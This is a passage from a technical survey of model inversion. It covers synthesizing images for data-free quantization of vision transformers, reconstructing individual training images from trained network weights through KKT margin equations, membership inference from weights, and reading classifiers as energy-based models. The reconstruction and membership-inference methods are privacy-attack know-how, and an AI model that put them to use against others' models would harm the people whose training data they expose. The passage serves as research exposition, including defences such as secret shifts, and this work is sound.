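Choi and colleagues credit that last result to an extra loss that makes each head of the quantized network imitate the corresponding head of the original, so it does not mean that the images were better than photographs. Without this loss, the synthesized images gave DeiT-B 62.11%, about three points below real data, and ViT-B only 39.67%, 28 points below. They saw a similar contrast with RepQ-ViT, a quantization method that normally uses real images. At 4 bits, switching to the synthesized images lowered DeiT-B from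 75.61% to 72.15% and ViT-B from 68.48% to 19.96%. MimiQ's images seem to be decent substitutes for some networks and poor ones for others, and a good fine-tuning procedure can hide the difference.

### Sparse images

Optimizing every pixel through a large transformer is slow. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) reports that making 128 images from DeiT-Base takes about an hour on one graphics processor. Two methods reduce this time by dropping patches, and their experiments also show how well inversion works with only a class loss and a smoothness penalty.

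Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, found that most of the background in a synthesized image stays close to the initial noise. Optimizing the background patches reduced the class loss only from 10.78 to 10.69, while optimizing the foreground patches reduced it to 0.12. Their method ranks patches by the class token's attention in the final layer. At steps 50, 100, 200 and 300 of 4,000, it discards the lowest-ranked 30% of the remaining patches, which leaves about a quarter of the image. On DeiT-Base, this made inversion 3.79 times as fast and cut computation by 76%.

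With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, DeiT-Base scored 77.51% when Hu and colleagues set its activation ranges from 32 sparse images. Complete images made with the same two losses, a class loss and a smoothness penalty, gave 75.99%. PSAQ-ViT's images, which add a patch-similarity term, gave 76.73%, and noise gave 11.09%. The patch-similarity term therefore added less than a point, so at this precision the network's own class predictions and a very simple prior are almost enough to set the ranges.

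The searches also picked up associations between objects and their surroundings. Some images generated to show a sunflower included what looked like a gardener, and some generated to show a bird included mountains and a lake. Hu and colleagues regard these as spurious correlations that the network memorized, much like the arms attached to Google's dumbbells. If they are right, the learned weights retain some information about which things occurred together in the training images.

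Heo and Choi dispute that discarded patches have little to offer. They tested four ways of keeping about a quarter of the patches: by highest attention, by lowest attention, at random, or from the top of the image. Students trained on the results reached between 92.52% and 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the high-attention patches did slightly worse than the others. With enough steps, whichever patches were kept came to show features of the class.

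Their method, Patch Rebirth Inversion, therefore keeps patches that Sparse Model Inversion would throw away. In the four-part version, after 1,000 steps the search removes the 49 patches with the most attention and saves them as one sparse image. It keeps optimizing the rest and removes another 49 after every further 1,000 steps, so a single run produces four images. The table shows the results for DeiT-Base. The CIFAR-100 columns give the accuracies of a large and a small student.

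| Method | Search steps per second | ImageNet, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | CIFAR-100, DeiT-Base student | CIFAR-100, DeiT-Tiny student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete images | 1.10 | 80.19% | 79.76% | 54.90% |
| Sparse Model Inversion, 76% removed | 3.92 | 79.85% | 77.55% | 24.31% |
| Patch Rebirth Inversion, four parts | 6.40 | 80.15% | 79.57% | 43.32% |
| Original network | – | 81.7% | 80.6% | 80.6% |

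These quantization scores are higher than those of Hu and colleagues partly because Heo and Choi fine-tuned the quantized network on 10,000 images, while Hu and colleagues only set quantization ranges. The two papers also report opposite results on whether a student learns better from sparse or complete images. With a DeiT-Tiny teacher and student on CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues report 90.08% for sparse images and 69.51% for complete ones. With a DeiT-Base teacher, Heo and Choi report 55.22% for sparse images and 76.67% for complete ones. Because the teacher and training procedure differ, these results don't establish which kind of image is better.

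The distillation scores should be discounted more heavily because the students in both papers had already trained on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues adjusted only a final linear layer. A student that already has good visual features only needs to learn how they map to ten or a hundred new classes. DAFL's student started without such features, so its 92.22% is stronger evidence about what the teacher's weights can supply than the 95.10% that Hu and colleagues obtained from DeiT-Base.

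In their most surprising experiment, Heo and Choi synthesized images for the class "airplane" alone and trained a student to copy the teacher's outputs on them. The student scored 93.84% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, against the teacher's 95.4%. Many of the images came from early in the search, when the teacher still gave some probability to cats, trucks and the other classes. Those probabilities were apparently enough to teach a pretrained student the other nine classes. Here too, the result provides a good deal of information about the teacher's outputs, but images synthesized only as airplanes do not reproduce the training distribution.

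### Putting the statistics back

In *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked with transformers and restored the activation statistics that these networks don't store. They used OpenAI's CLIP, whose image and text encoders are trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To teach CLIP new classes in stages without degrading its performance on earlier ones, they synthesized images of the earlier classes and mixed them into the later training.

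Their method works backwards from a target output for the last block of layers, searching for an input to that block that would produce it. This input becomes the target for the block before, and so on down to the pixels. A final search through the whole network then corrects accumulated errors. At each block, a penalty keeps the mean and standard deviation of the synthesized activations near those of real ones. A ResNet's batch-normalization layers supply these statistics, but for CLIP, Tong and colleagues computed them from real data and stored them.

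Tong and colleagues argue that the method still counts as data-free because a few means and deviations contain no identifiable information about the original images. That may address a privacy concern, but the numbers did not come from CLIP's weights. Lopes and colleagues did essentially the same thing in 2017, when they supplied an activation summary with the teacher. Tong and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian distribution to the encoder's outputs on real images for each class, and trained a small extra network on those outputs to help choose varied targets.

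On CIFAR-100, divided into ten stages, the synthesized images raised final accuracy from 79.40% to 81.06%, and on a set of 200 bird species from 61.07% to 67.26%. The main experiments vary the block-by-block start and the choice of targets but keep the stored statistics, so these gains do not show how much the statistics contributed. Hu and colleagues obtained recognizable flowers and birds from fine-tuned CLIP image encoders without stored statistics, using only a class loss and a smoothness penalty.

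### What came from the network

The table divides the ingredients of each method by origin. Every designer also knew the image size and the number of classes.

| Method | From the trained network | From the designers |
|---|---|---|
| DAFL | Class probabilities, final features | Convolutional generator, equal class shares, preference for large features |
| PSAQ-ViT | Class probabilities, patch vectors | Smoothness, preference for varied patches |
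| MimiQ | Class probabilities, attention maps | Smoothness, agreement between heads |
| SARDFQ | Class probabilities, attention maps | Smoothness, random attention blobs, several classes per image |
| Sparse Model Inversion | Class probabilities, attention ranking | Smoothness, schedule for discarding patches |
| Patch Rebirth Inversion | Class probabilities, attention ranking | Smoothness, schedule for saving patches |
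| Block-by-block inversion of CLIP | Output of each block | Layer statistics and class features measured on real images |

Zhong and colleagues quantized DeiT-S, a smaller relative of DeiT-B, to 4 bits. Noise gave 20.89% accuracy, images from the ordinary class loss gave 51.73%, all of SARDFQ's additions gave 62.29%, and real images gave 68.46%. The class loss, presumably with the smoothness penalty that SARDFQ always uses, therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between noise and real images, and SARDFQ's additions closed about another fifth. Replacing the random blobs with attention maps from real photographs gained only one more point, so the blobs did not have to be accurate. These shares may overstate the method's benefit, because Zhong and colleagues tuned several of its settings on this network.

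The smoothness penalty may not account for much of the first two thirds. When Choi and colleagues removed it from MimiQ and left out their extra fine-tuning loss, the accuracy of 4-bit DeiT-B fell from 62.11% to 56.88%, and that of DeiT-Tiny did not fall. Removing the class loss reduced DeiT-B to 6.78%, so agreement between heads is of little use unless the network's own predictions also guide the search.

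Inversion therefore keeps most of its practical success without saved statistics. On CIFAR-10, DAFL did as well as DeepInversion. When transformers are quantized to 8 bits, synthesized images can replace real ones with almost no loss of accuracy, and at 4 bits the loss ranges from a couple of points to more than 15. There is much less evidence that synthesized images can teach a new network to classify large, varied photographs. Choi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on MimiQ's images, and it classified 0.16% of real ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The small number of images may be part of the reason, since MimiQ normally makes 10,000, or about ten per class, and a network trained on ten photographs per class would also do badly. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a second classifier distinguished MimiQ's images from real ones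 99.99% of the time.

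## What gradient descent writes into the learned weights

The inversion methods above use a trained network's responses to inputs to get information about its training data. The weights are more directly connected to the data, because gradient descent built them by adding up contributions from the training examples. For some small networks, researchers have reconstructed individual training images from the final weights.

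### Updates made of training inputs

The first layer of a simple network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁. Suppose training minimizes half the sum of the squared errors (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the training examples. By the chain rule, the gradient for W₁ is

Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) d_i x_iᵀ

where d_i has one entry per neuron, measuring how much the network's output would change if the signal into that neuron rose a little. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's weights. A neuron's update is therefore a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a single number.

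For example, take two training inputs, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and a neuron whose multipliers are 0.5 and −0.2. The gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.8), and a step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.05, 0.02, −0.08). The multipliers will differ at the next step, but the inputs will be the same, so the total change is always a combination of the two input vectors. These combinations form a plane in three-dimensional space, called the span of the two vectors. Training never moves the neuron's weights in the direction perpendicular to that plane.

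Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, used this fact to estimate the subspace that contains a dataset. They trained two-layer networks on 100 inputs with 60 coordinates each, all from a 30-dimensional subspace, and estimated that subspace from the change in the first-layer weights. Their reconstruction method worked as well with the estimate as with the true subspace.

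The calculation needs the weights from before training. Published files rarely include these, although for a fine-tuned language model they can be taken from the public base model. The calculation also assumes training without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

We can learn little about individual examples even from their exact span. One hundred CIFAR-10 images span at most 100 of the 3,072 dimensions, which narrows a search considerably, but that subspace also contains every linear combination of the images, including blends and negatives.

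### The examples on the margin

A theorem about very long training gives a stricter condition on the final weights. It applies to networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The output f(x) is a single number whose sign is the predicted class. If y_i is the label of example i, the score y_i f(x_i) is positive when the network classifies that example correctly.

The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no constant terms after the first layer. Scaling up the weights of such a network raises every positive score, so high scores mean little unless we also consider the size of the weights. The maximum-margin problem asks for the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1:

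minimize over θ: ½‖θ‖², subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every i

Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, studied gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps on the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. They proved that once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly, the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions of the margin-maximization problem.

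The KKT conditions describe a balance of forces. When a ball comes to rest against the walls of a pit, gravity balances the push from the walls it touches, and the other walls play no part. Here the pull is towards smaller weights and each training example is a wall. An example pushes back only if its score is exactly 1, in which case it is on the margin. These are the examples that the network classifies least confidently. The balance is

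θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ f(θ; x_i)

where ∇_θ f lists the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. The coefficient λ_i is the strength of example i's push, which is never negative and is zero for examples off the margin. The complete list of weights is therefore a weighted sum with one term per margin example. The starting weights no longer appear, because the trained weights keep growing until the starting values are negligible by comparison.

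### Solving for the images

In this equation, an analyst with the published network knows θ and can compute ∇_θ f for any input. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, searched for the examples that would make it true. They created at least twice as many candidate inputs as there were training examples, labelled half of them +1 and half −1, and gave each a coefficient λ_i. They then adjusted the candidates and coefficients to minimize

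‖θ − Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇_θ f(θ; x_i)‖² + a penalty on negative λ_i + a prior on x

The extra candidates do no harm, since their coefficients can fall to zero. For images, the prior penalizes only pixel values outside −1 to 1. Unlike in ordinary inversion, the candidates must together account for every weight in the network.

Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points spaced around a circle, with alternating labels and no prior. Starting from 100 random candidates, the search found all 20 points, with a little noise. Ordinary inversion of the same network found seven.

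They then trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images. One network separated odd from even MNIST digits, with 88.0% accuracy on new images, and the other separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with 77.6% accuracy. The search recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but recognizable as particular photographs or digits, while ordinary inversion produced blurry class averages. Only three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons had weights that looked like a training image, so most of the recovered images were not directly visible in the weights of individual neurons.

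These results show that individual training images can be reconstructed closely from learned weights alone, without saved activation statistics, but the conditions were favourable. Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes over the data and started the first-layer weights very close to zero, which improved the reconstructions. They also ran the search 100 times with different settings, producing 100,000 candidates, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker without the data would need some other way to tell good candidates from noise.

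The method worked in some cases that the theorem does not cover, including a network with constant terms in every hidden layer. It worked less well as the training set grew, and convolutional networks were harder to attack. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks of this kind are still limited to training sets of at most a few thousand examples and mostly to simple fully connected networks.

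The well-reconstructed images were on or near the margin, as the theory predicts. An image that the network classifies very confidently has a coefficient of zero, so it contributes nothing to the equation. Even a perfect solution would therefore return only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, which are a biased sample of the training distribution.

### Moments and individual examples

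Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed a unique solution. It was encouraging that the equations outnumbered the unknowns. Each of their MNIST network's 1,786,000 parameters supplies one equation, while 500 images and their coefficients make only 392,500 unknowns.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that having more equations than unknowns is not enough. They studied two-layer networks of the form

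f(x) = Σ_j a_j (w_j · x)^k

where w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j, a_j is its outgoing weight and the power k is the activation function. With k = 1 the network is linear, and the KKT equation reduces to

w_j = a_j q and a_j = w_j · q, with q = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i

The training data affect the weights only through q, a weighted sum of the inputs, no matter how many neurons there are. Suppose two examples have the same label and coefficients of 1. The inputs (1, 3) and (3, 1) give q = (4, 4), and so do two copies of (2, 2).

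With k = 2, the equations depend only on the second-moment matrix, M = Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i x_iᵀ, which records how the coordinates vary together. Again with all labels and coefficients equal to 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the identity matrix. Rotating both points to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) gives the same matrix, so the weights of a network with squared activations cannot reveal which pair it was trained on. Like the means and variances in a batch-normalization layer, the weights summarize the inputs without determining any individual input.

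Cubic activations add third moments, which do distinguish the pairs. The cubes of the first coordinates add up to 1 for the original points and to 0.216 − 0.512 = −0.296 for the rotated ones. Shen and colleagues prove that with k = 3 or higher, the equations determine each margin example if the network and data meet certain conditions.

Their proof starts by defining, for k = 3, the function

F(w) = Σ_i λ_i y_i (x_i · w)² x_i

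The KKT equation for neuron j becomes w_j = 3a_j F(w_j), so the published weights give F(w_j) = w_j/(3a_j). With enough of these values to determine F everywhere, we can get the third moments from F. We can then use the third moments to calculate two second-moment matrices that weight the examples differently, and separate the examples by comparing these matrices.

The number of neurons needed depends on how complicated F is. With d inputs, each coordinate of F is a polynomial with

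N = C(d + k − 2, k − 1)

possible terms, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For MNIST's 784 pixels and k = 3, N = C(785, 2) = 307,720, made up of 784 squares and 306,936 products of two different pixels. Determining that many coefficients takes at least 307,720 neurons, whose weights must also point in sufficiently varied directions. With k = 4, the minimum is about 80.6 million. Shen and colleagues describe the required width as moderate, but even the smaller figure is more than 300 times the width of the layers that Haim and colleagues used.

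The theorem also requires the examples to have length 1 and to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Independence allows at most 784 margin examples. But each w_j is a combination of the margin examples, so the neurons can point in enough directions only if those examples span all 784 dimensions. So there must be exactly 784 margin examples, which would be true of few real training sets. The theorem shows that weights can determine individual inputs exactly, but it does not explain the success of the 2022 experiments, which used ReLU activations and 500 images.

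### Different examples that give the same weights

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about ReLU networks in *No Prior, No Leakage*. They removed the prior from the search and showed how to turn the true training set into other sets that satisfy the equation equally well.

A network with two neurons is enough to see how this works. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

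where x₁ is the first of two input coordinates, and let the training examples be (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Both have a score of exactly 1, and the KKT equation holds with both coefficients equal to 1. The first neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1, and only the example (1, 0) activates it.

Now replace (1, 0) with two examples, (1, 3) with coefficient ¼ and (1, −1) with coefficient ¾. For the first neuron, the equation gives

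- incoming weights: ¼(1, 3) + ¾(1, −1) = (1, 0)
- outgoing weight: ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 1 = 1

These are the same weights as before. Both new examples have a score of 1, so they are on the margin too, and neither activates the second neuron. With the same coefficients, the examples (1, 300) and (1, −100) would also give these weights. You can't tell from the weights which of these sets the network was trained on.

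Refael and colleagues prove a general version of this split. An example x with coefficient λ can become two points, x + sν with coefficient λt/(s + t) and x − tν with coefficient λs/(s + t), where ν is any direction and s and t are positive distances. Both new points must have the same predicted class as x and activate the same neurons. A companion result allows the reverse, merging two examples that share a label and a set of active neurons into their weighted average, which for photographs would look like a double exposure.

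Both operations work because a ReLU network is linear as long as the set of active neurons stays the same. Within such a region, ∇_θ f is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the equation depends on the region's examples only through their total coefficient and weighted sum. Shen and colleagues' linear network has the same limitation, but here it applies separately in each region.

How far apart the two halves can move depends on the data. In the example they can move any distance, because the training inputs never vary in the second coordinate and the weights therefore ignore it. Refael and colleagues prove that if the training examples of a two-layer ReLU network do not span the input space, then for any distance there is a solution whose points are all farther than that from the training set. These points can all lie on the margin. No set of 500 MNIST images spans the input space,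 which has 784 dimensions.

Many datasets only come close to lying in a subspace, and real training only comes close to satisfying the KKT equation. For these cases Refael and colleagues show that the halves can move apart along ν, in multiples of its length, by at least the smallest value over all neurons j of

|w_j · x + b_j| / (ε + γ|v_j| Σ_i λ_i)

provided that the predicted class stays the same. The numerator is the size of the signal into neuron j, b_j is the neuron's constant term and v_j is its outgoing weight. The number γ limits how much any training example extends along ν, and ε is how far the trained weights are from satisfying the equation. As both approach zero, the halves can move arbitrarily far. Directions in which the data vary a lot leave less room.

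A search may not find the other solutions even though they exist, so Refael and colleagues also ran the attack. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons on 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. They then started the candidates on spheres of different radii, as an attacker who did not know the data's scale might. Every search finished with a loss between 330 and 332, but the five best candidates were farther from the training set when the starting radius was farther from 1.

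An attacker therefore could not have used the loss to tell good reconstructions from bad ones. But the losses were well above zero, so the searches had not reached the exact alternative solutions the theorem describes. Some of the bad reconstructions may be due to incomplete optimization.

Shen and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran Haim and colleagues' attack on networks trained on 500 images. The loss fell steadily, but the reconstructions improved at first and then got worse. To address this, they split candidates during the search wherever doing so would lower the loss, which improved the reconstructions again.

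### Why the results do not conflict

Splitting an example usually fails in a cubic network because the gradient contains (w_j · x)², and the changes in this square do not cancel when the two halves move apart. An exception is a split along a direction perpendicular to all the training data. This leaves w_j · x unchanged, so a cubic network allows it too. Shen and colleagues require the examples to span the whole space and to have length 1, and either condition rules out this exception. The length requirement is itself a prior, and it excludes points such as (1, 3), which has length 3.16.

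The 2022 experiments did not use cubic activations, and their data did not span the space. Their networks had three layers rather than two, but perpendicular splits still satisfy the KKT equation there, since the first layer's weights are again combinations of the inputs. There must have been many wrong solutions. The search still found real images, most likely because it started from random candidates at a suitable scale and penalized pixels outside the normal range. These restrictions keep the search away from distant solutions, though they do not make the solution unique.

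To test this explanation, Refael and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel, then ran the attack without the range penalty. The reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images with a shift of 0.5 and failed completely with a shift of 5. Many of the reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as the merging result predicts.

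Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret shift to the training data as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to infer the range of the data from the model. The shift may also be hard to keep secret, because anyone who uses the network must apply it to new images unless the developer builds it into the first layer's constant terms.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, whereas Refael and colleagues argue that it makes a network less vulnerable, because the halves of a split can move farther apart as ε shrinks. Both can be right, because longer training makes the true examples fit the equation better but also allows alternatives farther from them. Its effect on reconstruction therefore depends on whether the analyst's prior excludes those alternatives.

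Built-in symmetry creates another ambiguity. If a network always gives the same output for an image and its mirror image, both versions have the same gradient, so a search based on the KKT equation cannot distinguish them. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks*, found that searches on such networks often settled near the average of the two versions, a symmetrical blur. For a network trained on 50 MNIST digits, the average dissimilarity between reconstructions and originals was 0.464. It fell to 0.285 when they generated the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, whose structure acts as a prior favouring natural-looking images. The KKT equation was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the prior.

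### Guarantees for networks of finite width

Loo and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover a complete training set from an infinitely wide network, given its starting weights. Tansley and colleagues later proved a related result for networks of finite width, but only for random-feature models. These are two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second.

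If the second layer starts at zero and training minimizes the squared error, its final weights are

θ = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i)

where φ(x) lists the outputs of the hidden neurons for input x and each α_i is a coefficient. This resembles the KKT equation, but every training example can contribute, whether or not it is near a class boundary. The analyst looks for inputs and coefficients that reproduce θ.

The guarantee again relies on moments. With a linear, squared or cubic activation, the weights depend on moments of one order. With infinitely many random neurons and an activation such as tanh, the weights depend on moments of all orders, so they determine the complete set of examples and coefficients. Tansley and colleagues calculate how closely a finite number of neurons approximates this limit. They conclude that in a sufficiently wide network, with high probability, every training example has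 a reconstruction within Δ of it, where Δ is a lower bound on the distance between any two training examples.

Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the required number of neurons is

128 C² M⁴ (2d + 1) (‖α‖₁ + ‖α̂‖₁)⁴ / c⁴

Here d is the number of inputs, M is the largest possible output of a neuron, C depends on Δ, and c is the smallest size of any α_i. ‖α‖₁ and ‖α̂‖₁ are the sums of the absolute values of the true and reconstructed coefficients. Since every α_i has size at least c, the last factor is at least n⁴ for n training examples. For 100 CIFAR-10 images and tanh (M = 1), the formula gives a width of at least 79 trillion × C² neurons. Unless C is tiny, nobody could build such a network, so the theorem is useful for showing that a finite width is enough.

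If the data lie in a known subspace of dimension r, r replaces d in the formula. One hundred images span at most 100 dimensions, which reduces the factor (2d + 1) from 6,145 to 201. But the first layer of a random-feature model cannot reveal that subspace, because training does not change that layer.

In practice, reconstruction works at ordinary widths. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two to five layers on 10 or 100 CIFAR-10 images, and their reconstructions improved as the networks became wider. In the widest networks, using only the last layer's weights worked better than using every layer's, and was much faster. On their synthetic data, restricting the search to the subspace estimated from the first layer roughly halved the width needed for a good reconstruction. The theorem doesn't cover any of these networks, because it requires neurons with bounded outputs and a frozen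 first layer.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the starting weights, the number of training examples and their common length. These assumptions exclude many of the alternatives that Refael and colleagues constructed, such as splits, which add an example and change the lengths.

### When the analyst already has the candidates

The strongest prior is a collection known to contain the training examples. Golbari and colleagues use the KKT equation to determine which members of such a collection the developers trained on. Because the inputs are fixed, their gradients are known, and only the coefficients λ_i are unknown. If the collection has fewer members than the network has parameters and the gradients are linearly independent, at most one set of coefficients can satisfy the equation. Splitting or merging points can no longer produce other solutions, because the analyst can only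 use points in the collection.

In experiments, training images tended to receive larger coefficients than other images. The method outperformed earlier membership inference attacks when the attacker had only the weights and a collection containing the training set. It remained competitive when the collection contained only 10% of the training set. Training images far from the margin are harder to detect, since in theory their coefficients are zero.

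## A classifier as an implicit model of its inputs

The attacks on margin examples are attempts to recover particular inputs. A broader claim is that every trained classifier contains a model of its whole input distribution, and that an analyst could sample from this model.

A classifier computes p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x. A model of the inputs would instead compute p(x), the probability density of the input itself. (Language models do this explicitly, since they assign a probability to any text.) Together the two quantities give the joint distribution of inputs and labels,

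p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

but the usual classification loss depends only on p(y|x).

### Reading the logits as energies

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. If f_y(x) is the logit for class y, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp f_y(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used the same logits to define a density over inputs. They treated −f_y(x) as an energy, a score that is lower for more probable combinations of input and label, and set

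p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

where Z is the total of exp f_k(x) over every class and every possible input. Adding up over the labels gives

p(x) = Σ_y exp f_y(x) / Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the softmax, so the network's predictions stay the same. Nobody can compute Z for images, but it also cancels when we compare two inputs. Suppose a two-class network gives one image the logits 3 and 1 and another the logits 5 and 3. It assigns both images to the first class with 88% probability. The sums of exponentials are 22.8 and 168.5, so the implicit model gives the second image 7.4 times the density of the first.

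Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that every standard classifier contains a hidden generative model. This is algebraically correct, but it does not establish whether that model's density resembles the training distribution.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The second image's logits are the first image's logits plus 2. That difference doesn't affect classification, but it accounts for the whole factor of 7.4 (e²). More generally, we can add any function g(x) to every logit. The softmax's numerator and denominator both gain a factor of exp g(x), which cancels, so p(y|x) doesn't change for any input. But the implied p(x) is multiplied by exp g(x), then renormalized with a new Z. A suitable g could make static the most probable kind of image.

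*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that g can also change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily without changing the classification loss or its gradients. Grathwohl and colleagues deliberately used this freedom to train the logits to fit the density of the inputs as well as the labels. The objection applies when their formula is used on networks trained only to classify.

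*Learning Generative ConvNets via Multi-grid Modeling and Sampling* (Gao, Lu et al., 2017) describes a kind of classifier that avoids the objection. One of its classes is a background category with a known density, such as white noise. The difference between a class's logit and the background's logit measures how much more probable an input is under that class than under the background, and g cancels from the difference. Exponentiating the difference and multiplying by the known density gives the density of the class, up to a constant factor. Ordinary classifiers have no class whose density is known in advance, so this method doesn't apply to them.

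The objection also explains the role of the regularizer in model inversion. Taking logarithms of the joint distribution gives

−log p(x, y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x)

The first term on the right is the class loss L(f(x), y). Inversion minimizes L(f(x), y) + R(x), so R(x) takes the place of −log p(x). In effect, the analyst assumes that p(x), the only factor the classifier's predictions don't provide, is proportional to exp(−R(x)), and looks for the most probable input of class y.

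### Three datasets with one classifier

A two-dimensional example shows how much is missing. Let each input be a pair (x₁, x₂), and let classes A and B be equally common Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ and centres μ_A and μ_B. With unlimited data, the best classifier has the log-odds w · x + b in favour of A, where

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B) and b = −½(μ_A + μ_B) · w

All three datasets below give w = (2, 0) and b = 0. In the third, the centres are 8 apart along x₁, and dividing that distance by the variance of 4 gives w₁ = 2.

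| Centres of A and B | Variances of x₁ and x₂ | g(x) that gives the true density |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 and 1 | −x₁²/2 − x₂²/2 |
| (1, 10) and (−1, 10) | 1 and 1 | −x₁²/2 − (x₂ − 10)²/2 |
| (4, 0) and (−4, 0) | 4 and 1 | −x₁²/8 − x₂²/2 |

We can write this classifier with logits x₁ for A and −x₁ for B. Adding the function g in the last column to both logits gives the correct log-densities for that dataset, up to a constant. The datasets therefore differ only in g, which does not affect classification.

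An analyst who inverts this classifier can recover the ratio of the class densities, exp(2x₁). At x₁ = 1, for example, an input is 7.4 times as probable under A as under B. This ratio rules out some datasets, such as one with centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a variance of 4 along x₁, which would give w = (0.5, 0). But the analyst cannot tell where the data lie or how spread out they are. Any cloud of points that is symmetrical about x₁ = 0 would give the same best classifier if we labelled each point A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)).

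Gradient descent on the class loss for A, starting from (0, 0.3), increases x₁ forever and leaves x₂ at 0.3. The classifier's most confident predictions are for inputs far from the centres of all three clouds. Adding the penalty λ(x₁² + x₂²) makes the search stop at a point that depends on λ. The search ends at (1, 0) if λ is 0.119 and at (4, 0) if λ is 0.000084, but no λ takes it to (1, 10).

Saved means and variances of the inputs would distinguish the three datasets, but this classifier has only w and b. Large networks with different weights can compute the same function, so attacks that use the weights themselves, such as those based on the KKT equation, have more information to use. Methods that use only a large network's class probabilities have the same limits as in the example.

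### Which density does training choose?

One can reply that although g is arbitrary in theory, in practice gradient descent and the architecture lead to one particular set of logits, which may happen to give a good density.

We can work out part of what training chooses for the last layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is p(y|x) − 1 for the correct class and p(y|x) for each of the others. These add up to zero, so training pushes the correct logit up exactly as much as it pushes the others down in total. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors over the classes. Weight decay shrinks this sum towards zero, so the average logit approaches the same constant for every input.

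Training therefore does determine g, but by a rule unrelated to where the data are. In the two-dimensional example, keeping the average logit constant gives the logits x₁ and −x₁, so the implied density is proportional to exp(x₁) + exp(−x₁). This density is lowest along the line between the classes and grows without limit on both sides, so Z is infinite and no such distribution exists. The result is the same for all three datasets.

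Deep networks might still do better. Their hidden layers could respond more strongly to photographs than to static, as DAFL assumes, which would give photographs larger logits and a higher density. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

The first evidence against it comes from fooling images, meaningless patterns that a network classifies with confidence. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labeled the image a car with more than 90% confidence. The result was still unstructured noise. Such a network can still classify real photographs very well, because it only has to detect whether an image is more like a car than like the other nine classes. But under the energy reading, if the ten logits average zero for both images, an image classified with 90% confidence has at least 5.8 times the density of one on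 which the network is completely undecided.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the implied density more directly, using an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they added Gaussian noise to real images, the ordinary network gave the noisy versions a higher density than the originals. They trained three variants. The first used score matching, which adjusts the slope of the implied log-density to match that of the real one. This requires training data but not Z. The second used anti-score-matching, which deliberately makes the match worse. The third only penalized steep logits. For each network, they synthesized images by starting from a random image and changing it to increase a class's logit. They then measured how often a separately trained classifier assigned the results to the intended class.

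| Training | Accuracy on real images | Synthesized images assigned to the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on steep logits | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The ordinary network's 59.47% is far above the 1% expected from guessing, so its logits do lead towards features that another network associates with the class. But anti-score-matching cut this to 16.40% while lowering accuracy by only three points. Evidently, networks can classify well with very different implied densities, in practice as well as in theory. None of the four networks produced realistic images. The network trained with a penalty on steep logits scored best, although that penalty has no explicit density objective, so smoother logits may matter more for this test than an accurate p(x).

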